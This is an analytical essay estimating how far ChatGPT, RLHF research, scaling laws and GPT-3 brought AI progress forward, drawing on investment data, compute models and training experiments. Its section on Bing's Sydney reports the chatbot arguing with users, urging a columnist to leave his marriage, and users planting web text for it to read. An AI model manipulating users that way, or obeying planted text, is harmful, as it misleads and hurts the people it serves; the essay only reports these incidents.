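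One commenter in the 2023 thread thought even that was too high. The commenter calculated that if four companies each invested $50 billion and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people $300,000 a year to work on AI. These companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each, so the commenter guessed $50 billion for all four together. Adding $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%. The commenter admitted that the ratio of equipment to salaries might be far too low. By 2026 each of the four companies in Fitzgerald's count planned to spend at least $135 billion on equipment and buildings, so a shortage of staff evidently did not prevent spending on this scale.

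The later data also give values for G. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their 2026 plans amount to growth of 1.7 times a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the five. At that rate, a 2% rise in investment saves 14 days and a 5% rise saves 34. But AI progress depends more directly on computing power than on dollars, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the savings are 8 and 19 days, assuming computing power rises by the same percentage as investment.

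### Why the data cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect

An analyst at Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, says that growth in data-centre spending has been particularly strong since the launch of ChatGPT, when "AI fever took hold". The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused the boom that began in 2023, but it does little to show that it did, because GPT-4 followed within four months and the laboratories kept releasing better models.

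Stanford HAI's series on corporate AI investment is also weak evidence that ChatGPT did not matter. Investment fell by 21% in the year after the release, but it had already fallen by 30% the year before, and it might have fallen further in 2023 without ChatGPT. The series also would not have included Google's internal response to ChatGPT.

An effect of $10 billion would be hard to detect even with perfect data, because corporate AI investment fell by $52 billion between 2022 and 2023 and rose by $329 billion between 2024 and 2025. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to know to within a few percent what investment would otherwise have been.

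It is also unclear whether the rise will last, and Christiano's estimate depends on that. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the same five companies. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending was $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. That had not happened since 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. If the early enthusiasm leads to early cuts, the speed-up could be smaller than the formula suggests. Fitzgerald, however, thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

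### What models of a slowdown imply

Research on what would happen if compute grew more slowly offers another check on the conversion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how METR's time horizons depend on compute. In their model a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also use compute, and ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. Both compute and time horizons had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Putting these facts into the model gives

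growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. When the model also counts researchers' labour and lets staff numbers keep growing as before, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues studied lasting changes in the growth rate, but their equations also cover a one-off rise that lasts. More compute allows larger training runs and, through extra experiments, eventually improves the methods. The time saved is again ln(1 + x) / ln(G), where G is now the yearly growth factor of compute. For OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. A 2% rise then saves 6 days and a 5% rise saves 15, or about 1 to 2 weeks. Christiano guessed the same range without a model.

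The agreement is encouraging but only weak evidence. To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest versions, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive. Their model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more chips. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute should have started growing more than twice as fast too, but chip sales figures show no such jump after 2024.

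The model gives far longer delays for a lasting slowdown than any discussed in the 2023 exchange. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in better methods partly offsetting this.

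The same paper explains why a change of pace matters so much more than a head start. One of its extrapolations, which actual progress has since outpaced, starts from OpenAI's o1 model with a time horizon of 39 minutes. If time horizons doubled every 218 days, they would reach one month about 4.8 years after o1's release. A 5% longer starting horizon would bring that date forward by 15 days, while 5% faster growth throughout would bring it forward by 83 days.

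Both Christiano and Habryka treated ChatGPT mainly as a one-off addition to investment, although Habryka allowed for extra money attracting more and for a small chance of a large effect on racing. If the release also made investment grow faster for several years, the speed-up could be much larger than either of them estimated. Suppose that investment grew by a factor of 1.7 a year from 2023 to 2026 and would have grown by a factor of only 1.5 a year without ChatGPT. It would have reached its 2026 level 11 months later. The 1.5 is invented, and no available data show what the real figure would have been.

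## Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Judging that claim requires knowing how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF if safety researchers hadn't, and how good a chatbot companies could have built without it in the meantime.

Suppose another group would have produced RLHF N months later, and a substitute would have given companies a share s of its value during those months. The safety researchers then brought forward at most

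(1 − s) × N

months' worth of the technique's benefit. With a delay of two years and a substitute three quarters as good, that is six months' worth. It is an upper limit because the technique is of little use until there are models good enough to apply it to.

### How soon another group would have built it

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have developed it once it did. He thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well compared with the alternatives. Christiano wrote that Schulman had similar research tastes to his own and so "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

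Habryka was unpersuaded, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's later career fits both descriptions. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment. But by then he had spent years improving ChatGPT, and about six months later he left Anthropic and joined a new AI company.

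Habryka said that RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would have persuaded him more. He knew of no laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of the same people worked there. He also thought that the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT had given others time to build one. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

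The record of the large laboratories mostly supports him. OpenAI's first paper applying RLHF to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), had Irving, Christiano and Amodei among its authors. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he co-wrote its RLHF papers of March and September 2022. Anthropic published a paper on its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and several of the paper's authors had come from OpenAI. Google worked more independently but did not go as far. In January 2022 its researchers described LaMDA, a chatbot they had trained on dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. LaMDA used what it learned from the ratings to score several candidate answers and choose among them. This is close to having a reward model, but Google did not use the scores for reinforcement learning.

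The evidence from outside the large laboratories favours Christiano. Warnell and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas, published *Deep TAMER* in September 2017, three months after Christiano's own paper. They used a person's live feedback to teach a neural network to play a bowling video game. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used just 800 rated translations to train a model to predict people's ratings, then used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. This was RLHF on text, sixteen months before OpenAI's first paper on it. Böhm and colleagues did something similar for news summaries about two weeks before that OpenAI paper. Jaques and colleagues, at MIT and Google, had also already used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on signs of approval in people's conversations.

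All of these groups published after June 2017, so they could have borrowed from Christiano and colleagues. But they had their own reasons for using human feedback, since they wanted better translations, summaries or game-playing programs. It is therefore hard to imagine a world in which nobody thinks of RLHF.

It is easier to imagine that nobody would have turned RLHF into a product for some time. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Some of that scepticism lasted. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta recall that many of their team at first preferred supervised training and found reinforcement learning obscure, but that it proved highly effective for its cost. Meta released that model in July 2023, nearly eighteen months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its first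 language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions in general. So a large company could take that long to adopt the method even after it had been published. It is unclear how much longer the scepticism would have lasted without OpenAI's example.

The relevant delay probably starts later than 2017, though. In mid-2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI helped Christiano build a prototype on an older kind of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. The early start had little commercial value until GPT-3 arrived in 2020. The argument against the work's impact that Christiano found most compelling is that researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked better at a smaller scale, since most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work that well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later.

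RLHF would also have become easier to build over time. Christiano expected that models might eventually predict people's judgments well enough to need little or no new human data. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model supplies many of the comparisons. Given this history, a delay of six months to two years from when models were good enough seems a reasonable estimate. The delay could have been longer if companies had been content with supervised training.

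### How well supervised training works instead

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He attributed its popularity partly to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. Habryka called this the likely crux of their disagreement. He thought that good training examples would have been much harder to produce than comparisons, and that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over the chatbot, for instance to stop it saying controversial things. Christiano replied that examples, if anything, give finer control. He said that supervised fine-tuning was just somewhat worse, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

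The best experiment from that period is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 and about 40 contractors. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Contractors compared InstructGPT's answers with those of other models, and a win rate of 50% would mean no preference.

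| Opponent of the largest InstructGPT model | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | about 73% |

The last row matters most here. RLHF clearly improved on supervised training, but contractors still preferred the supervised model's answer about a quarter of the time. The paper's most famous result is that an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but this is weaker evidence about RLHF because the small model had also received supervised training. A preference rate also doesn't measure s, since contractors might prefer an answer nearly every time for a small improvement in tone that no customer would pay for.

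An earlier experiment by Schulman's colleagues is closer to what Christiano had in mind. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues, with Schulman as the last author, trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser by having it imitate people. Adding reinforcement learning produced answers that people preferred to the imitator's 58% of the time. When the imitator instead wrote 64 answers and the researchers picked the one a reward model scored highest, the figure was 68%. So Schulman's team already had "something else equally good", at least for this task. This method took a lot of compute to run, however, and its reward model was trained on human comparisons, so it would have been available without reinforcement learning but not without learning from comparisons.

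*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) later showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from the mathematics of RLHF, so without RLHF it might not have appeared as early.

### Two OpenAI models and a thousand examples

Participants in the 2023 thread mostly based their arguments on text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained the first with supervised fine-tuning and the second with RLHF, and released the second days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences. A developer who used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another commenter had run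 small informal Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better from its first day.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI apparently had people rate the model's answers, then fine-tuned it on the highest-rated ones. Some commenters considered that a form of reinforcement learning. If they are right, the comparison shows only that one way of using human ratings is a bit better than another. The two models might also have learned from different data. The original GPT-3 was older and weaker than the base model they shared, so supervised training accounts for only part of the big improvement the developer noticed.

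Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested supervised training more directly in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

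Those figures include ties. Against text-davinci-003, LIMA won 44% of the comparisons, lost 35% and tied the rest. LIMA matched a product trained with RLHF after fine-tuning on only a thousand examples, which is good evidence for Christiano's view, but it also had a newer underlying model. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also says the model was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer.

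Companies may have wanted RLHF for its robustness. One commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised training at producing good answers but considerably better at avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. Another replied that the importance of avoiding bad answers depends on the use, since they didn't care how bad the worst answer was when they generated five and chose the best. For such a user, s is close to 1, but it could be much lower for a company worried about bad publicity.

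### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon learned its internal name, Sydney, and found it could be hostile and strange. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reports that the chatbot argued with people and tried to convince a newspaper columnist to leave his marriage.

Habryka thought this settled part of the argument. As far as he could tell, Microsoft had spent a few months training Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. If he was right, s for a public chatbot would be low.

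Microsoft has disclosed only part of how it trained Sydney. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* says that OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022 and that this model was much more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft later confirmed that it was an early version of GPT-4. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal story in which OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down. Engadget's summary of the same story says OpenAI was concerned about using GPT-4 without further training. Neither summary specifies what training was missing.

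The claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF comes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Willison quotes it in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* as speculation that matches some of his own suspicions. Branwen proposed that OpenAI had kept its human-feedback data to itself and that Microsoft, rushing to beat Google, had fine-tuned the model on whatever sample dialogues it had. He noted that Microsoft launched its chatbot, Sydney, only ten weeks after ChatGPT, that its staff described fine-tuning and filtering but never reinforcement learning, and that Sydney tended to repeat itself as untuned models do. On 1 March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Mikhail Parakhin, mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" when explaining an update. This suggests that Microsoft was using some RLHF by then, but it doesn't show whether the original Sydney had any.

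A participant in the RLHF thread, apparently Christiano, accepted Branwen's account but drew the opposite conclusion, that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF, and neither repeated itself like Sydney. Habryka found this plausible but remained somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training alone, Sydney would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT. Microsoft first tried a cruder remedy, limiting the length of conversations, but by March it was using RLHF. Nobody could therefore test Habryka's claim, though Microsoft's use of RLHF is consistent with his prediction about the remedy.

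Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. It had a different underlying model and could read new web pages, including articles and posts about its own odd behaviour. Users exploited this by planting text for it to find. Parakhin also said that in long conversations the model stopped distinguishing its own messages from the user's and started continuing the user's side of an argument.

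So Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF itself, and an estimate of s based on it would probably be too pessimistic. Microsoft had only months to prepare its chatbot, whereas companies in a world without RLHF could have had years to improve supervised training. But Sydney does support Branwen's broader point that accuracy on standard tests can't show how much trouble a chatbot will cause when thousands of people try to provoke it. Comparisons like those between the two davinci models may therefore make supervised training look like a better substitute for RLHF than it was.

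### What newer models add to the evidence

These comparisons are from 2021 to 2023. Companies have since used reinforcement learning for much more than pleasing human raters, and results from 2025 suggest that imitation alone has limits that the earlier work couldn't have shown.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any example solutions. A program checked whether each final answer was right, so nobody had to rate the model's answers. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then tried two ways of improving a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on the same competition, while supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions written by a larger model, brought it to 72.6%.

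Imitation therefore beat reinforcement learning, but it needed a teacher model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) also depended on such a teacher. It repeated something like the LIMA experiment for mathematics, using 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Together with a trick that makes the model reason for longer, this raised accuracy on the competition from 26.7% to 56.7%. Without a strong teacher, somebody would have had to write such solutions by hand.

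Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it didn't have, by comparing models before and after training. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. In their experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This resembles the commenter's guess about RLHF and bad answers. A customer who sees only one answer will value that reliability highly.

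Chu and colleagues (2025) also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training by changing the rules of a card game and a navigation task after training. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed better under the new rules, while supervised models had largely memorised the old rules. Supervised training still helped reinforcement learning by giving the models a stable answer format.

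A program supplied the rewards in all of these experiments, so they do not measure the value of human feedback. They could still be relevant to the speed-up from RLHF if OpenAI's years of practice with RLHF helped the company develop reasoning models sooner. But specialists like Schulman had an obvious reason to try reinforcement learning on language models with or without human raters. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time, if any, the earlier practice saved.

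### From delay to speed-up

The table calculates (1 − s) × N for delays that seem plausible given the history of RLHF. It uses a wide range of values for s because the experiments don't determine s.

| Share of value from a substitute | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |

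These figures are months of benefit from RLHF, and AGI comes sooner by less than that. Converting them into a change in AGI's arrival date also requires an estimate of how much RLHF contributes to the pace of AI progress. Suppose the field would move 10% more slowly without RLHF or a substitute (an invented figure). A two-year delay in RLHF would then delay AGI by about a week if the substitute is 90% as good, five weeks if it is half as good, and eight weeks if it is a quarter as good.

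The same reasoning shows that Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about RLHF than about ChatGPT's release. Habryka's "at least half" implies that s was at most 0.5 for ChatGPT, so RLHF accounts for at least 4 to 8 of his 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano gave no number, but if "very similar" means 90%, RLHF accounts for a tenth of his 1 to 4 weeks, or one to three days. Their estimates for ChatGPT's release differ by a factor of 4 to 8, while their implied estimates for RLHF's part in it differ by a factor of at least 20 to 40. The extra factor of five comes entirely from how well they thought supervised training would have worked.

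A single value of s is a simplification. Christiano thought that RLHF would become more important over time, but also that others would become more likely to develop it. If s fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over a two-year delay, it would average 0.7 and the loss would be 7.2 months of benefit. Most of that loss would come in the second year, when a rival group would have the strongest reason to finish its own version.

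If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the original research did less good as well as less harm. One commenter concluded that Christiano's contribution must in that case have been roughly neutral. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. But the good and the harm need not shrink by the same proportion. A company that wants a pleasant chatbot can make do with supervised training, whereas a safety researcher who wants to study how RLHF fails needs RLHF. If supervised training is 90% as good as RLHF for products and useless for that research, getting RLHF a year early gives companies the equivalent of a five-week head start and gives researchers the whole year.

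## Lead-time comparisons for scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano himself apparently wrote the comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that described language-model training as a stronger charge against safety-motivated people than RLHF. He didn't say the critics were right about language-model training, and he gave no number for its effect.

The simplest way to estimate lead time is to find the next group that reached the same result and count the months in between. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and the Chinese company Huawei released a slightly larger language model, PanGu-α, in April 2021. By that count GPT-3 had a lead time of 11 months, but the world would not necessarily have waited 11 months longer without OpenAI.

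Huawei's researchers knew about GPT-3, which *PanGu-α* (2021) cites, so the 11-month lag shows only how long they took to follow a published result. It doesn't show when they would have had the idea by themselves or persuaded anyone to pay for it. A published result normally helps those who come after, so the lag should be shorter than the delay would have been without GPT-3, and 11 months is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. The true delay could still be shorter than 11 months, because a group beaten to a result may drop its own project or hold it back until it has something bigger, and a rival may finish its model long before publishing.

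Work that other groups did before a result came out, or at the same time, is better evidence because they had nothing to copy. There is a good deal of such work on scaling laws.

### Scaling laws before January 2020

A team at the Chinese company Baidu got there first for training data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years' worth of processor time to train systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of data. In all four areas the error fell along a curve of the form

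error = α × m^β,

where m is the amount of data and α and β are constants for the task, with β negative. For models that predict the next word β was about −0.066, so doubling the text multiplied the loss by 2^−0.066, or 0.955. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues drew the practical lesson as well: a company could use such curves to project how much computing power it would need to reach a given accuracy, and it was worth continuing to scale up.

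By December 2017 Baidu had published much of what later made scaling laws commercially useful. But the team had no formula for compute, and it tested language only on recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time and which transformers soon replaced. Its work was also partly connected to the people whose influence is in dispute. Amodei had been at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, and the team cites a 2016 speech-recognition paper he co-wrote there as an earlier example of such a scaling curve. But it also cites a 2001 language study that found a similar pattern, so the observation didn't depend on him.

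A formula for data and model size together came in September 2019, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, found that once a model does clearly better than guessing, its error is roughly proportional to

a / n^α + b / m^β + c,

where n is now the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and the other letters are constants. The constant c is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. If data are scarce the first term dominates, and a bigger model hardly helps.

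Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted this formula to small training runs and used it to predict the error of larger ones. For a well-known set of labelled photographs, they fitted it to models at most a sixteenth of the full size, trained on at most an eighth of the data. The mean gap between predicted and actual error in the larger runs was 4.5%. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, it was 0.5%. They also derived the ratio of model size to data that reaches a given error with the least compute. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

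Kaplan and colleagues noted that this paper appeared after they had finished their own work, so the two groups reached similar laws independently. The outside group published about four months earlier, so OpenAI had no lead on the combined effect of data and model size.

In January 2020, OpenAI added a scaling law for compute, tested on transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, about 37 times the size of Rosenfeld's largest model. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's proportions barely matter. For example, a shallow, wide network came within 3% of the loss of a much deeper one. They advised laboratories to train bigger models and stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle. They estimated that this reaches the same loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training until the loss has almost settled.

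Baidu's curves for word prediction imply that a model twice as large needs about 2.7 times as much text, while OpenAI's imply about 1.7 times. OpenAI's result was the better argument for building very large models, but it seems to have understated how much data they need, since DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The university group already had most of the mathematics for the compute law, and several companies had the computers to test it on large models. It therefore seems only weakly plausible to me that the law would have taken about a year longer without OpenAI.

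Three papers are very little evidence. Baidu's example also suggests that knowing the scaling curve wasn't enough to make a company build a giant language model, because Baidu didn't use its findings to build one in the 25 months between its paper and OpenAI's.

The scaling law may have mattered mostly because people who believed it influenced OpenAI's budget. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the smooth fall in loss as a reason to expect that a much larger model would also be better at picking up new tasks. To the extent that the law sped up AI by leading to GPT-3, adding its lead time to GPT-3's would count the same months twice.

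### Language models before and after GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every word). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) said it was the largest known dense language model when OpenAI unveiled it. GPT-3's new ability was to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. On a trivia test, it got 64.3% of the questions right with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat comparable models that researchers had fine-tuned for the test.

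The method was much less new. Brown and colleagues describe it as similar to the one behind OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. To match GPT-3, a rival mainly needed computers, text and some confidence that the result would justify the cost.

The table lists dense models only and uses publication dates, since the companies rarely disclosed when they trained a model.

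| Model | Organisation | Published | Parameters (billions) | Months after GPT-3 | Did it respond to GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | −7 | No, it came earlier |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | −3 | No, it came earlier |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 0 | |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 | 11 | Probably |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 15 | Unclear |
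| HyperCLOVA | Naver | September 2021 | 82 | 16 | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 17 | Partly, at most: both companies had earlier projects |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 19 | Partly |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 23 | Unclear |

HyperCLOVA is the clearest case of a response to GPT-3. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), researchers at the South Korean company Naver call it a Korean variant of GPT-3 and set out to answer questions that the GPT-3 paper had left open. *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on using language models in mental-health services, describes PanGu-α's design as similar to GPT-3's except in the last layer, which makes it likely, but not certain, that PanGu-α was also a response to GPT-3.

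The lead time also depends on what counts as the same result. Huawei's Chinese-language model of the same size as GPT-3 appeared after 11 months, and Jurassic-1, an English model of almost exactly that size, appeared after 15. If a rival has to be clearly better, the lead was perhaps 19 months. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported at that point that Gopher had beaten the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared.

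Gopher also shows how misleading publication dates can be. DeepMind's training dataset dates from November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper and more than a year before Rae and colleagues published. They trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same number as GPT-3, though Gopher was 60% larger. DeepMind seems to have at least started from OpenAI's recipe.

The journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI includes evidence about whether other developers would have scaled up language models independently. She reports that Irving circulated a memo arguing for larger language models soon after he moved to DeepMind in October 2019, but DeepMind gave the idea more resources only after GPT-3. Irving had brought the memo with him from OpenAI, so DeepMind's work wasn't fully independent. At Google, according to Hao, the head of research, Jeff Dean, wanted to pool the company's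 computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for an expensive technology without a clear account of what it was for.

Taken at face value, this suggests a delay of years, but Google's leaders can't have been quite that reluctant, because Google published PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also all built language models of 8 billion parameters or more before GPT-3, and all three would probably have built larger ones before long.

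The computing power was certainly within their reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which for GPT-3 gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Hao writes that Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a machine containing 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Assuming each chip performs 30 trillion useful operations a second, the machine would need about 12 days to train GPT-3. A company of Google's size could have obtained that much computing power, so the delay without OpenAI depends mainly on how long somebody else would have taken to decide to spend the money.

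### Distance above the compute trend

Another measure of GPT-3's lead doesn't rely on followers at all. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g every year, and that a new model uses r times as much as the trend predicts for its date. Then

months ahead = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g).

The earlier formula for investment also works for compute, here with the lead in months. If compute grows fivefold a year, a model with twice the expected compute is about 5 months ahead (12 × ln 2 / ln 5).

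| Compute relative to trend | Growth of 3.3 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 17 months | 12 months |

The first growth rate is roughly that of OpenAI's compute from 2019 to 2025, based on the figures Whitfill and colleagues used. The other two are assumptions.

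Rae and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute an order of magnitude above that of earlier work, citing Microsoft's Turing-NLG. If Turing-NLG was on the trend when Microsoft announced it in February 2020, compute growing fivefold a year would have taken 17 months to reach GPT-3's level. GPT-3 arrived three months after the announcement, which would make it 14 months early. It would be 20 months early if compute grew 3.3-fold a year, and 9 months early if it grew tenfold.

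Turing-NLG may not have been on the trend, because a single record-breaking model can sit well above or below it. Parameter counts give a rough check. Brown and colleagues list the transformer language models that came before GPT-3, and the largest size rose from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020. That is a 170-fold increase in 20 months, or about 22-fold a year. If that rate had continued, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in November 2020, which would make GPT-3 only six months early.

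Growth of 22-fold a year couldn't have lasted, though. It was possible because the first models were so cheap that companies could multiply their size many times before anyone had to approve a large budget. After GPT-3, the record rose only from 175 billion to 540 billion parameters in 23 months, or 1.8-fold a year. At that pace, starting from Turing-NLG's 17 billion, nobody would have reached GPT-3's size until early 2024. That date is surely too late, since growth after GPT-3 was slow partly because OpenAI had taken such a large step.

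A lead of six to 20 months is therefore reasonable, with 14 months as a middle figure. Rivals took 11 to 15 months to publish a model of the same size, which falls within that range. This agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because the trend calculation assumes that somebody would have taken each next step on schedule, which Hao's sources doubt, and the rivals had OpenAI's paper to help them.

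The formula also gives a rough upper limit on the value of OpenAI's advice to train bigger models and stop early. Reaching the same loss with 65% less compute is equivalent to having 2.9 times as much compute, which is worth about 8 months at fivefold annual growth. This is a one-time gain, and it applies only to a laboratory that would otherwise have trained its models until they had almost stopped improving. It also depends on the 2020 estimate being correct, and the later DeepMind result suggests that a different balance of model size and data would have saved more.

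### Open models and the speed of copying

Developers trying to catch up have more to work with today than Huawei had in 2021. One running measure of this is how many months it takes for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to match the best closed model. If that lag is short, a leading company's head start may seem to matter little, because someone else will soon have an equally capable model.

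The inference fails for the same reason as with PanGu-α, but more severely. Developers of open models can read what the leaders publish and see from the leaders' products which abilities are possible. Sometimes they can also train directly on a leading model's answers, as Muennighoff and colleagues did to build s1.

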